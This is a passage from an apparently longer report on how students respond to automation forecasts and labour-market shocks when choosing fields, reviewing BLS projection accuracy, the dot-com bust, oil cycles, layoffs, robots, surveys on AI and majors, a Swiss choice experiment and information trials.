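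A mistaken forecast of shortage harms a student more than a mistaken forecast of decline usually does. A student put off radiology by a forecast of decline could still become another kind of doctor, but a physicist who trained for a predicted shortage could not get back six years of doctoral study and several more in temporary research jobs. Some physicists limited the damage by using their mathematics and programming in finance and software. Universities and laboratories lost little and gained skilled, inexpensive researchers.

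### Why famous failures are a poor sample

People remember these forecasts because they failed. Journalists returned to Hinton's remark on its anniversaries, but they don't write such articles about typists who were correctly told to learn something else. A student who judged forecasts only by the famous failures would ignore every warning, including the kind that proved right for teamsters.

Some forecasters anticipated the more recent decline in retail sales jobs. In 2013, Frey and Osborne gave retail salespeople a 92 percent probability of automation, while the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) expected their numbers to be stable in its ten-year projections. Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, reports that employment in retail sales began to fall after 2014. Anyone who relied on the BLS projection instead of Frey and Osborne's chose the less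 accurate forecast. However, online shopping may explain the decline better than machines in shops, in which case Frey and Osborne were right partly by luck.

A fairer test counts every forecast in a set, whether or not it came true. BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* does this for the agency's own 2014–24 projections and finds that they got the direction, growth or decline, right for 86 percent of occupational groups. That is only slightly better than predicting growth for every group, which would have been right for 82 percent, because 18 of the 22 major groups grew.

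BLS also compares its projections with those of a simple model that keeps every occupation's share of total employment constant. The error for each occupation is the gap in percentage points between its projected and actual shares. Across the major groups, BLS's errors add up to 9.6 points and the simple model's to 11.5. Across detailed occupations, which matter more to a student, the totals are 19.6 and 21.1. BLS's projections were closer for 475 detailed occupations and the simple model's for 345.

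| Occupational group | BLS error (points) | Simple model's error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Office and administrative support | 1.44 | 2.07 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Computer and mathematical | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Healthcare support | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Education, training and library | 0.41 | 0.35 |

Much of BLS's advantage comes from production, office work and healthcare practitioners. Machines had been replacing workers in the first two for decades, so the projections seem most useful where automation is already under way. They offer some help to a student choosing between factory work and nursing, but less to one who wants to know whether a new technology will cut jobs in an occupation that has always grown.

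The projections were much worse on the size of changes. Average growth over the decade was 12.9 percent, about double the 6.5 percent BLS had projected, partly because in 2014 the economy was still recovering from the 2008 recession. Heppner also finds that BLS has historically underestimated how much the mix of jobs would change, by a factor of two to three. The number of data scientists grew by 553 percent, against a projected 23 percent. A student who relied on that projection would have expected growth, but far less than occurred.

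BLS has long been cautious. Rosenthal (1997), a BLS official, concluded that the bureau's projections for 1995 had captured the major trends. At the start of the 1980s, some analysts had used BLS projections to argue that technology would create mainly low-skilled jobs. Bishop and Carter later checked the bureau's projections in *How accurate are recent BLS occupational projections?* and found that they had tended to underestimate the growth of skilled work. Students who acted on the analysts' argument would have gotten too little education.

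Frey and Osborne's ranking also does reasonably well on this fairer test. Cavounidis and colleagues found an 18 percent gap between the top and bottom of the scale across all the occupations they could follow, not just the memorable ones. At that rate, programmers, who were rated at 48 percent, would fall about 9 percent behind the lowest-rated occupations in six years, which is too small a difference for most people to give up a career they prefer.

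That record does not apply to the newer exposure scores, which rank well-paid graduate work as most exposed, rather than routine jobs that machines had already been replacing. No one can yet test these scores over ten years, and a student who starts a four-year course now will be six years into a career before that test is possible.

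## How students responded to earlier booms, layoffs and machines

Students cannot wait ten years to see whether a forecast was right, so many go by what has already happened to an industry. Economists have measured this response by comparing students in places hit harder by a shock with similar students elsewhere, which separates the response from other changes in education at the time.

### The dot-com bust and the fear of offshoring

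Internet companies' share prices fell from March 2000 until 2003, and employment in the US computer industry dropped by 15 percent. In *Local Labor Markets and Human Capital Investments*, Weinstein (2022) compared what happened to computing degrees at universities in areas with many computer-industry jobs and areas with few.

Employers saw no drop in new computing graduates for four years after the dot-com crash began in 2000. Computing's share of US bachelor's degrees peaked in 2003 and began to fall with the class of 2004, the first to start college after the crash began. Students already enrolled in computing in 2000 did not switch away, perhaps because their courses would have counted for little in another field. New students reacted sooner, though mildly at first. Brotherton reported a slight fall in new computing majors in 2001 and 2002 in *On the Technology Job Market*.

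In a 2017 version of the study, Weinstein compared the classes of 2004 to 2008 with those of 1998 to 2000 at the same universities. In an area like Austin, where one job in eight was in the computer industry, research universities awarded about 8 percent fewer computing degrees. The same estimates imply a drop of about 32 percent at Stanford, in Silicon Valley, and no drop where the industry was small. The drop from the peak was larger than these figures because computing was still gaining students in 2000.

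Students near a computing cluster might have reacted more because they heard more about bankruptcies, or because they expected to look for work nearby. Weinstein tested this with a survey of first-year students. Among those who had moved at least 350 miles to study, students from San Jose responded to the boom and bust much like similar classmates from elsewhere, but among less mobile students, those from San Jose responded more. Local job prospects seem to have mattered more than local news, and it is sensible for students who plan to stay in San Jose to follow its job market.

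Students in these years also heard that programming would move abroad. In 2002 the consultancy Forrester Research forecast that 3.3 million American service jobs would go to countries such as India by 2015. The effect of this fear is hard to separate from that of the bust, because the same students faced both. But an employer can move a programming job abroad from San Antonio as easily as from San Jose, so fear of offshoring should have put students off everywhere. The larger falls near computing clusters look more like a response to the bust. Still, across the four shocks in Weinstein's published study, the extra response at the most exposed universities accounts for only 15 to 45 percent of the national change in relevant degrees, so a nationwide fear could still have had a large effect.

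The offshoring forecast was more accurate for computer programmers than for graduates of the degree as a whole. Between 2000 and 2007, BLS's count of employed programmers fell by about a quarter, while its count of software engineers, who often hold the same degree, grew by about a third.

The number of computing degrees awarded in the United States fell from about 59,000 in 2004 to about 38,000 in 2009. Students who avoided the field in the middle of the decade missed the chance to enter a growing occupation as part of a small graduating class, though the smallest classes graduated into the recession of 2008–09. Students later returned to computing. In *Should you still major in computer science?*, Cooper puts the number of early-career computing graduates in 2024 at more than three times the 2009 figure.

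Degrees at research universities were further below their pre-crash level in the classes of 2004 to 2008 than in the next few classes. Weinstein suggests that the earlier students who stayed away from the field may have overestimated how bad the bust was or how long it would last. But they may have had good reason to stay away, because a poor first job can hold down a graduate's pay for years. Later students may also have entered because the earlier ones had left the field short of graduates.

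The bust hurt people who had trained during the boom. *How IT Specialized Majors Pay Off* (Liu, 2024) found that Swedish graduates with specialised computing degrees earned a large premium if they started work in the boom years. Two years later, new computing graduates earned less than other graduates.

Weinstein found similar local responses in finance. After the 2008 crisis, business degrees fell by about 13 percent at private universities in the areas with the most finance jobs and by 4 percent in those with the fewest. Public universities in finance centres awarded more business degrees, so some students may have changed university and kept their subject. Students already in their third year when the crisis hit also moved out of business, which suggests a business degree is easier to leave than a computing degree.

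Choosing a major based on current demand worked out better in Delaware, where a 1981 law drew banks and credit card companies to the state. By the late 1980s, the share of business degrees at universities within 15 miles of Wilmington had risen by 3.8 percentage points, or about 15 percent. More than 50 miles away, the effect was about 90 percent smaller. The finance industry kept growing there until at least 2000, so these students had picked a field with local jobs. Weinstein also found signs that the students who left science for business and the humanities had low grades.

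### Oil prices and the students who followed them

Oil prices jumped in 1973 and again in 1979, then began to fall in 1982. In *Industry Fluctuations and College Major Choices*, Han and Winters (2019) studied how these changes affected petroleum engineering and geology, the two degrees most closely tied to the industry. They grouped American graduates in science, engineering and mathematics by the year they turned 18, and compared those born in six oil states (Alaska, Louisiana, New Mexico, Oklahoma, Texas and Wyoming) with those born elsewhere.

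| | Petroleum engineering | Geology |
|---|---|---|
| Share of oil-state science graduates before the boom | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Extra change in the boom (turned 18 in 1972–81) | +0.85 points | +0.91 points |
| Extra change from boom to bust (turned 18 in 1982–91) | −1.1 points | −1.5 points |
| Year in which the peak group turned 18 | 1981 | 1978 |

The "extra" changes are in addition to those among people born in other states. Students elsewhere moved in the same direction, so the full response was larger.

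Geology enrolment rose and fell faster than petroleum engineering enrolment. Han and Winters attribute this to differences between the courses. A student who has started another science degree can usually move into geology, whereas petroleum engineering is more specialised and follows a fixed programme. In 1980, only 15 states had a university that taught it.

That delay hurt students. The group with the largest share of petroleum engineers turned 18 in 1981, a year before prices began to fall, and would mostly have graduated around 1985. The pattern resembles a cobweb, but cheap oil hurt these graduates more than a glut of engineers did. They mistimed their training, but it is harder to say that they overreacted. Oil had been expensive for eight years when they enrolled, and they could have foreseen the bust only by predicting that the oil-exporting countries would stop cooperating.

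### Layoffs close to home

Students get much more specific news from a mass layoff than from an oil price. Acton (2021), in *Community College Program Choices in the Wake of Local Job Losses*, linked the records of about 735,000 people who finished high school in Michigan between 2009 and 2016 to notices of mass layoffs and plant closures. She used the industry's usual mix of jobs to estimate which occupations each layoff affected, then compared enrolment in related courses across counties and years.

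One more layoff per 10,000 working-age residents reduced enrolment in related community college programmes by 0.8 percent the following year. If a hospital laid off 100 people in a county with 100,000 working-age residents, about 55 of the lost jobs would, by Acton's method, be health jobs that community colleges train people for. If the county had 2,000 school-leavers a year, about 31 would normally enter a typical group of programmes. The average response implies that one or two of those 31 would choose something else.

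Students responded mainly to layoffs in their last year of high school, just before they had to choose. Layoffs elsewhere in the state had no detectable effect. Layoffs in the year after students left school had none either, so there is no sign that students saw job losses coming. But few people can predict a plant closure, and Acton chose these events partly for that reason.

The students who turned away still went to college, mostly in programmes that call for similar skills. Layoffs in health care pushed students towards childcare, cooking and similar courses, which have tended to lead to lower pay. Earlier research in Michigan had found large gains in pay from health programmes, especially nursing. One hospital's layoffs are weak evidence of what nurses will earn over the next forty years, so this is probably the clearest case of likely overreaction in these studies. But Acton did not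 follow the students' later pay, and a student who wanted to stay in a county with one hospital may have had few other employers.

Students from better-off families responded somewhat more than disadvantaged students. Acton suggests that they may know more about the local job market or get more guidance. But better-informed students could easily also react more strongly to one bad year, so it isn't obvious which group chose better. Rural students responded much more than urban ones, and almost all of the response to health layoffs came from women.

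Slower changes in employment have a clearer effect. Grosz (2022), in *Do Postsecondary Training Programs Respond to Changes in the Labor Market?*, compared job trends over several decades with the qualifications awarded by California's community colleges. When an occupation's share of employment grew by one percentage point, its share of completed courses grew by about half a point. Changes in what students wanted to study explain most of this, and extra places at the colleges explain less.

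A half-point rise in graduates looks slow. If these courses supplied every new worker, an occupation would need a full extra point of graduates just to keep its larger share of employment, and more while it was growing. In practice, employers also hire people who trained elsewhere or learned on the job.

Students across American higher education showed the same preference for lasting changes. Bardhan, Hicks and Jaffee (2010), in *How Responsive is Higher Education?*, matched degrees from 1984 to 2008 with employment in related occupations. The number of graduates responded weakly to short-term changes in wages and moderately to longer-term changes in employment.

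### What a recession does to the choice of subject

In a recession most occupations hire less, so students cannot avoid the problem by choosing a different industry. *Investment over the Business Cycle* (Blom, Cadena and Keys, 2021) examines whether they choose different subjects anyway. It relates the subjects chosen by more than fifty birth cohorts of American graduates to the national unemployment rate when each cohort was 20, allowing for long-run trends in each subject.

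In the 2015 version of their paper, Blom and colleagues estimate that each extra percentage point of unemployment shifts a total of 3.2 percentage points of men's degrees and 4.1 points of women's between subjects. A typical recession raises unemployment by about three points, so it would shift roughly 10 points of men's degrees and 12 points of women's. When unemployment rose, men moved towards engineering, accounting, business and natural science, women moved towards nursing, accounting and computing, and both moved away from sociology and education.

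Graduates' mid-career earnings were the best single predictor of which subjects gained. They explained 39 to 47 percent of the variation, much more than how quickly graduates found their first job. This suggests that students were considering their pay decades ahead, but not necessarily that they were responding to new information about it, since engineers also earned more than sociologists before each recession. The recession may simply have made students care more about money and security.

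The move towards better-paid subjects recovered about 0.6 log points of expected earnings in a typical recession, or roughly a tenth of the earnings lost by graduating in one. This estimate assumes that students who chose engineering because of a recession earned what engineers usually earn, but they may have been less suited to it. The data also cover only people who completed a degree, so anyone who switched to a harder subject and dropped out is missing.

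Recessions push students towards well-paid graduate occupations, which are highly exposed to AI according to most of the newer models. If fear of AI has the same effect as fear of unemployment, it could push them towards these occupations too.

### Robots in America and Germany

The spread of industrial robots is the closest precedent for AI because it was also a form of automation. Between 1993 and 2007, American firms installed about 120,000 robots, mostly in manufacturing. In *Automation and Human Capital Adjustment*, Di Giacomo and Lerch (2023) compared local labour markets that adopted more robots with those that adopted fewer, and found that four people enrolled in college for every additional robot. Most of them went to community colleges, and graduates shifted towards more applied subjects. In an article about an earlier draft, Di Giacomo and Lerch describe the new students as mostly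 aged 18 to 35 and studying for two-year degrees.

Their explanation changed between the versions. In the article, they stress that robots widened the pay gap between people with and without a degree. In the published study, they conclude that more people enrolled mainly because the wages they gave up by studying had fallen. An 18-year-old who can no longer get a factory job gives up less by enrolling, even if she has no opinion about the future of robots. If the published explanation is right, most of the new students were reacting to job losses that had already happened.

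Germany installed far more robots per worker, and young people there bore most of the adjustment. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) used the mix of industries in each of 402 counties to predict how many robots the county would gain between 1994 and 2014. Factories in counties with high predicted gains tended to keep their existing workers and move them to new tasks, but hired fewer beginners, so more beginners found work in services instead.

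In German counties, the share of employed people aged 30 or under with a university degree rose by 0.11 percentage points for each additional robot per 1,000 workers, and the share with an apprenticeship fell by 0.09 points. A county with ten extra robots per 1,000 workers would therefore have seen each share shift by about one point over twenty years. Young people also moved into less routine jobs, which usually pay better.

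Some of that shift may reflect where graduates lived rather than what they had chosen to study. The figures count people working in a county, and Dauth and colleagues found that service employers in exposed counties attracted workers from other regions. Neither robot study provides much evidence about delay, because both measure changes over more than a decade.

Experienced workers responded differently. Bertermann, Dauth and colleagues (2025), in *Training or Retiring?*, found that robots increased training in Germany mainly in local services, which the robots affected only indirectly. In manufacturing, where firms installed the robots, more workers retired early.

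### Reacting to lost jobs and reacting to a forecast

These studies show that students respond to the job market. New students changed their choices within about a year of a shock, while those partway through a specialised degree usually stayed in it. The average response was modest, and it was strongest when the shock was local.

It is much harder to judge whether the response was the right size, because students cannot tell from layoffs alone whether the jobs will return. In the earlier worked example, a four-year degree costs $100,000 and brings in extra pay worth $340,000. If a bust removes the extra pay for the first two years after graduation, the student loses about $33,000 of it, and the degree is still clearly worth taking. If the jobs never return, she loses all $340,000. Enrolling is worthwhile unless she thinks there is at least a 67 percent chance that the jobs are gone for good.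 The jobs came back after the dot-com crash, but most telephone operators' jobs did not come back in cities that mechanised their exchanges.

Enrolment figures do not show what odds students had in mind, or how many had a second choice that was nearly as good. An 8 percent fall in computing degrees could be an overreaction by students who wrongly expected a permanent collapse, or a reasonable choice by students who already found another subject almost as appealing. Telling these apart would again require data on later earnings.

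Studies that compare places can also miss the effects of automation forecasts, because a forecast can reach students in different cities at the same time. If a warning about AI put off a fifth of would-be programmers in both San Jose and San Antonio, a study comparing the two cities would find no effect. The fear of offshoring may have worked this way. It was the only forecast among these shocks, since in the other cases the boom, layoffs or robots had already arrived when students chose.

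## What surveys and experiments show about beliefs and choices

Comparing places can miss the effect of a forecast, so researchers also question people directly. Some surveys ask students and workers what they expect or whether AI has changed their plans. Other studies ask people to choose between hypothetical jobs. Information experiments give randomly chosen people facts about jobs, then compare their beliefs or choices with those of people who didn't get the facts.

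### What students and workers believe

Many students know little about the job market even before they consider automation. *The Effect of Labor Market Information on Community College Students’ Major Choice* (Baker, Bettinger and colleagues, 2018) found that fewer than 15 percent of a sample of Californian community college students could correctly rank broad fields by how graduates fared. On average, the students overestimated salaries by 13 percent and underestimated the chance of being employed by almost 25 percent. A student who made both errors would underestimate expected earnings in a field by about 15 percent (1.13 × 0.75 ≈ 0.85).

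The errors also vary by field. Ruder and Van Noy (2017), in *Job Security and the Informed Major Choice of U.S. University Students*, surveyed nearly 3,000 students at a four-campus public university system. Few expected secure careers in healthcare or education, although graduates' records showed that these were the most secure of six fields. Most students planning to study science or technology thought their own field was the most secure, but its recent graduates reported the third-lowest job security. Students with these beliefs would be slow to leave computing and might overlook nursing if they left.

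Workers' answers about losing their jobs to AI depend heavily on the question. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026), American workers on average put the chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20 percent. In the Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, 10 percent of workers in 2025 said they were worried about losing their own job to it. *What is Work For?* (2026) asked about the next ten years, and 40 percent of white-collar workers and 29 percent of manual and service workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job.

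A 20 percent chance over two years is a hazard of about 10.6 percent a year, above the 8.2 percent at which the four-year degree in the earlier example stops paying for itself. But a worker who loses a job to AI at one firm may find the same job at another, so the hazard for the whole occupation should be lower. The average is also a poor guide to what the typical worker expects. It would be 20 percent if every worker answered 20 percent, or if a quarter answered 80 percent and the rest answered zero.

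In the Boston Fed survey, 10 percent of workers worried about their own job, while 60 percent expected AI to cause layoffs or reduce the number of workers in their industry. These expectations are compatible, so the gap between them isn't necessarily wishful thinking. If an industry cuts a tenth of its staff, everyone in it can correctly predict the cuts and nine in ten can correctly expect to keep their job.

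It is also unclear whether the most exposed workers worry most. *What is Work For?* finds more concern in white-collar occupations, as the newer exposure scores would suggest. In the Boston Fed data, concern about losing one's own job was highest in consumer services (23 percent) and leisure services (21 percent), where people do much of the work in person.

### Students who say AI changed their plans

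The largest survey of students' reactions is the Lumina Foundation-Gallup study of 3,801 American college students aged 18 to 59. In October 2025, Lumina Foundation and Gallup asked them whether AI had made them think about changing their field of study, and whether they had changed it. The figures in the table come from Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* and Axios' *AI is making college students change majors*.

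| Students | Gave at least a fair amount of thought to changing field | Say they changed field because of AI |
|---|---|---|
| All | 47% | 16% |
| Men | 60% | 21% |
| Women | 38% | 12% |
| Studying for an associate degree (usually two years) | 56% | 19% |
| Studying for a bachelor's degree | 42% | 13% |
| In vocational programmes | 71% | 26% |
| In technology programmes | 70% | 25% |

The higher figure for associate degrees makes economic sense, since a student on a two-year course loses less by starting again. Over half of business, humanities and engineering students had also thought seriously about changing majors. Students in healthcare and natural sciences were the least likely to have done so, at 34 percent each, according to Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *AI Pushing Students to Consider Changing Majors*.

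The last two rows group students by their current programme, which makes them easy to misread. A quarter of current technology students say they changed field because of AI, so AI must have drawn many of them into technology or from one technology programme to another. Yet 70 percent of technology students have thought seriously about changing. Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* points out that the survey asked students whether AI affected their choice, but not how. A student who left computing for nursing would give the same answer as one who left history for data science.

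About one in seven students said preparing for AI and other new technology was an important reason they enrolled, and 12 percent cited concern about its effect on the job market.

The 16 percent is probably too high an estimate of the share of students who changed field because of AI. Gallup recruited respondents from an online panel whose members volunteer to take surveys. Weighting can correct for age or sex, but not for whatever makes some people volunteer. Careless answers can also inflate the estimate when few people have done what the survey asks about. If 10 percent of students had really changed field because of AI, and one respondent in ten picked yes or no at random, 14 percent would answer yes.

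People's stated reasons are also hard to interpret, because students often change field anyway. *Opening the Black Box of College Major Choice* (Ersoy and Speer, 2022) reports figures for students who entered Loyola Marymount University, a selective private university in Los Angeles, between 2017 and 2019. Of those who declared a major on arrival, 19 percent had switched by the start of their third year, all before ChatGPT was released. If 13 percent of bachelor's students have now switched because of AI, either switching has risen sharply or many of these students would have switched without AI. Someone who disliked programming and also worried about AI might honestly give AI as the reason, especially if the question mentions no others.

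A survey of 2,000 students by Superhuman, a company that sells AI writing software, asked a broader question. Axios' *The big college major rethink* (2026) reports that 22 percent of these students had changed their major or concentration because of concerns about the job market. That figure should include everyone who switched because of AI or other job worries, yet it is only six percentage points above Gallup's. The samples differ, but the small gap is another reason to doubt that students can separate AI from their other worries.

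A Dutch survey found much less effect. In *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?*, Alpizar-Chacon, Keuning and colleagues (2025) surveyed 410 computing students at 23 institutions. The 80 high-school students among them said whether the rise of generative AI had affected their decision about studying computing. About 63 said it had made no difference, nine said it had influenced them positively, and eight negatively. Twenty-two of the 80 had once considered a computing degree but no longer did. Even if all eight negative answers came from this group, most of the 22 had dropped the idea for other reasons.

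These students were already taking an optional informatics class, so the survey missed anyone whom AI had put off earlier. Eighty students are also too few to detect a small effect. But unlike Gallup's question, this one recorded whether the influence was positive or negative, and the two kinds of answers almost cancelled out.

Worry was more common among students who had already committed themselves. In the Dutch survey, 59 percent of research university students felt worried about generative AI, compared with 36 percent of high-school students. But worried students do not necessarily leave. *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which did not include students who had already left computer science, found that most computer science students felt some stress about AI replacing jobs. On average, they mildly disagreed that they had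 considered leaving their field, or had left one, because of it (3.21 on a seven-point scale).

### Choosing between invented occupations

A student who avoids an AI-exposed occupation may fear losing the job, or may not want to work with a chatbot all day. Gschwendt, Viarengo and Zöllner (2026), in *Generative AI and Career Choices*, designed an experiment to separate these motives. They ran it between February and April 2025 with 7,285 Swiss adolescents aged about 15, as part of an official survey with a 68 percent response rate. Swiss students choose between a specific apprenticeship and a general education that leads to university at around that age, so the decision was familiar to them.

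Each adolescent saw three pairs of occupations and chose which of each pair to train for over several years. The occupations differed in only four ways:

- monthly pay, which was CHF 6,500, 7,000 or 7,500;
- the risk that new technology would completely replace the occupation within five years, which was 10, 30 or 50 percent;
- the share of daily tasks done with generative AI, which was 10, 40 or 70 percent;
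- whether the occupation involved continuing education, meaning regular training outside working hours.

An occupation's risk of disappearing and its use of AI varied separately, so an adolescent could see one that used AI heavily but was fairly safe, or one that used little AI but was likely to disappear.

The analysis gives each occupation a value *V*, which adds up its pay, risk, AI use and continuing education, each multiplied by a weight. The probability of choosing occupation A over occupation B is then

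P(A) = e^(V_A) / (e^(V_A) + e^(V_B))

Gschwendt and colleagues estimate the weights on features such as pay and risk that best explain adolescents' choices, and let these weights differ from one adolescent to another. They divide the weight on risk by the weight on pay to calculate how much extra pay would make up for more risk.

| Change in the occupation | All | Young women | Young men |
|---|---|---|---|
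| Automation risk 20 points higher | +CHF 853 | +CHF 920 | +CHF 790 |
| AI used in 20 points more of the tasks | +CHF 113 | +CHF 187 | +CHF 49 |
| Continuing education offered | −CHF 639 | −CHF 606 | −CHF 673 |

*Monthly pay needed to make up for each change. A minus sign means they would accept lower pay.*

Adolescents wanted extra pay of about 12 percent of the median Swiss monthly wage of CHF 7,000 to accept an occupation with 20 points more automation risk, but under 2 percent to accept one with 20 points more AI use. Fear of losing the occupation therefore deterred them much more than dislike of the technology did.

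Young women asked for CHF 130 more than young men for the same rise in risk, and almost four times as much as young men for the same rise in AI use. Differences in school grades, preferred type of education and interest in working with people or with their hands did not explain the second gap. In the Gallup survey, men were more likely to change field because of AI, which seems to conflict with these results. But male students may be more likely to study technology, or to have moved towards AI, and the Gallup question counts moves towards AI as well as away from it.

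Adolescents' dislike of AI also depended on how much of it the job involved. They would give up CHF 215 a month for each 20-percentage-point increase in AI use between 10 and 40 percent of tasks, but wanted an extra CHF 462 a month for each 20-point increase between 40 and 70 percent. If automation risk did not rise with AI use, they would on average give up CHF 101 a month for 20 points more AI use, and CHF 157 if the occupation also offered continuing education. Young women valued the extra AI use only when the occupation offered continuing education.

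Whether CHF 853 is too much or too little depends on what an adolescent would earn if the occupation disappeared, which the experiment did not specify. The formula from the earlier worked example gives a rough answer, using the same course length, working life and discount rate. Suppose the five-year risk rises from 10 to 30 percent and the yearly hazard stays at its new level. An extra CHF 853 is about right for someone whose fallback pays CHF 800 a month less. Someone who would earn CHF 2,000 less should ask for about CHF 2,100. If the risk ended after five years, CHF 853 would be about right for a fallback that paid CHF 3,000 less.

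By this measure, the adolescents do not seem to have overreacted to the risks they were given, and some may have asked for too little. Because they were told the odds, the experiment cannot show whether they exaggerate the risk in real occupations.

Adults seem to dislike automation risk much more than young people do. According to Gschwendt and colleagues, Cattaneo, Gschwendt and Wolter's *How Scary Is the Risk of Automation?* (2025) found that adults aged 25 to 65 would want extra pay equal to 34 percent of the median wage to accept 20 percentage points more risk. Adults have usually built up more specific skills, and younger participants in that study minded the risk less. But the two experiments described jobs differently, so age may not explain all of the threefold gap.

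A known weakness of hypothetical choices is that nobody has to live with the result. Gschwendt and colleagues also kept the highest and lowest pay only CHF 1,000 apart, because larger gaps had dominated the adolescents' choices in a pilot study. Pay differs by much more between real occupations, so adolescents choosing among them might care less about risk than the CHF 853 figure suggests.

### What happens when researchers supply the facts

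Information experiments test whether better knowledge changes what people do. In an influential early experiment, published in 2015, Wiswall and Zafar asked students at New York University what they expected to earn in different majors and how likely they were to choose each. They then told the students what people with those degrees earned and repeated the questions. Students revised their expectations, and higher expected earnings made them somewhat more likely to choose a major, but their taste for the subject mattered more.

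Ruder and Van Noy tested how students respond to information about job security. All the students saw median earnings in six fields, and a randomly chosen group also saw each field's unemployment rate, the range of earnings, and how secure graduates felt in their jobs. This group became more confident about job security in healthcare and education, and less confident about it in science and technology. The study found no evidence that the extra information changed the majors students expected to complete, even though about 90 percent of college students rate job security as essential or very important in a job.

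Ersoy and Speer gave first-year students at Loyola Marymount seven sets of facts in random order, and asked after each set how likely they were to choose each group of majors. On average, students moved between a third and two-thirds of the way from their old belief to the figure they saw. A student who expected a 60 percent chance of a job and read that it was 90 percent would then expect a chance of between 70 and 80 percent. Information about employment, the number of credits a major required and the flexibility of later work changed how likely students said they were to choose a major, but information about earnings did not.

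That result gives some reason to think a warning about automation could affect choices, because such a warning is news about employment. The evidence is not strong, though, since each student answered the same question about majors up to ten times and may have changed an answer out of fatigue or to please the researchers.

Two trials tracked students' actual choices and found different results. In Chile, Hastings and colleagues gave applicants information about the costs of degree programmes and graduates' earnings. The information changed which programmes some of them chose, with the largest effect on students from poorer families. In Finland, Kerr and colleagues gave students in their last year of school information about earnings. According to Ruder and Van Noy, this had a large effect on what students expected to earn but no effect on what they chose.

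The two trials contradict each other less than they appear to. The Chilean students responded most when their beliefs had been furthest from the truth, and preferences about subject and location limited the response. Students can also choose a better-paying programme in the same subject, whereas advice about automation usually involves giving up the subject, which is a much bigger change.

*Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (2023), by Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner, reports a survey experiment with German workers about automation itself, which the experiments above did not address. Workers on average underestimated how much of their occupation machines could do, especially in the most automatable occupations. Telling them the estimated share made them more concerned about their future at work and, in highly automatable occupations,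 raised the proportion willing to take further training by about five percentage points. But saying yes in a survey doesn't commit anyone to training, and a short course is a smaller step than leaving an occupation.

People seem to react less to predictions of when AI will arrive. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang showed people forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive on different dates between 2026 and 2060. Those who saw earlier dates became slightly more anxious about losing their jobs. But the forecasts did not meaningfully change when they expected job losses to occur, or their support for policies such as retraining.

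This is the most direct evidence on how people respond to forecasts of timing, and it suggests that they mostly ignore them. They could have had good reasons, such as expecting employers to adopt AI slowly or having seen earlier predictions fail, but a difference of more than thirty years covers most of a career.

### Why beliefs shift more than choices do

Many students have already made up their minds before a study begins. About a third of the first-year students in Ersoy and Speer's study were 100 percent sure of their field at the start, and the information they were given rarely changed their answers. Students in Ruder and Van Noy's study also tended to be nearly certain they would choose their preferred major.

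In the choice formula from the Swiss experiment, bad news affects an undecided student's choice far more than a nearly certain student's. If bad news about programming lowers the value of programming by one unit, a student who was evenly split between programming and nursing now has a 27 percent chance of choosing programming. A student who was 99 percent sure of programming still has a 97 percent chance. The first student's probability falls more than ten times as far, even though both students changed their beliefs by the same amount.

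Students also learn most about fields they are not considering. They have little reason to look up the prospects of a major they don't want, so their beliefs about it are less accurate and new information changes them more. Ruder and Van Noy (2017), in *Labor Market Expectations and Major Choice for Low-Income, First-Generation College Students*, found that earnings information lowered students' own expectations mainly for majors other than the one they preferred. Such information can change students' beliefs without changing their plans, as when a future engineer learns that teaching pays less than she thought.

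Jobs are also only part of why people choose a subject. According to Ruder and Van Noy, the community college students Baker and colleagues studied gave the most weight to enjoying the courses. For a student who would dislike nursing, a moderate increase in the risk to programming may not make nursing the better choice. She can understand the news and still reasonably stay with programming, so a small change in choices doesn't prove that students are underreacting.

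When students receive career information matters more than how much they receive. Ersoy and Speer suggest that it would work better before college, when more students are undecided. Swiss 15-year-olds choosing an apprenticeship are still at that stage, but most American third-year students are not. An adviser who waits for better forecasts may therefore reach students after they have made up their minds.

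Good advice also has to cover the alternatives, because telling a computing student that programming is risky helps her little if she wrongly believes that healthcare jobs are insecure too. The Swiss results suggest that advisers should also distinguish automation risk from AI exposure. Adolescents preferred an occupation in which AI helps with 40 percent of the tasks to one in which it helps with 10 percent, as long as the automation risk was the same. If an adviser presents exposure as danger, some students will avoid work they would have liked.

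Advising undecided students has a drawback, because those who benefit most from accurate information are also the easiest to mislead with a wrong forecast. In the Chilean trial, poorer students responded most, and they can least afford to train for the wrong occupation. Advisers should therefore present forecasts as a range, even though a single date would be simpler to explain.

### A trial that will follow students into work

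A trial at Michigan State University should provide better evidence on AI. Chuan (2026) and three co-investigators registered the plan, *Adapting to AI*, in April 2026, when the trial was listed as "in development". They aim to recruit 3,000 undergraduates and randomly assign them to two groups. One group explores an interactive chart that ranks occupations by AI exposure and talks to a chatbot about AI's effects on those occupations. The other sees the same occupations arranged by first letter and talks to a general career chatbot.

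The researchers will ask about beliefs and intended careers before and after, then link the answers to university records of courses, majors and graduation, and later to employment data. The trial is due to run until 2036, so unlike a one-time survey, it can show whether students who say they will change field do so, and how those who change fare at work.

The trial may still miss modest effects. With 1,500 students in each group, an effect of 0.072 of a standard deviation, the smallest the trial should detect according to its registration, would have only about a 50 percent chance of reaching statistical significance. An 80 percent chance would require an effect of about 0.10 of a standard deviation. If a tenth of students would normally choose computing, that means a change of three percentage points, or nearly a third of the usual number.

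## Applications and enrolment since ChatGPT

The Michigan trial runs until 2036, but students have been making real choices since ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Researchers can track those choices through search logs, applications and enrolment records, without relying on what students say about their motives.

### Swiss apprenticeships

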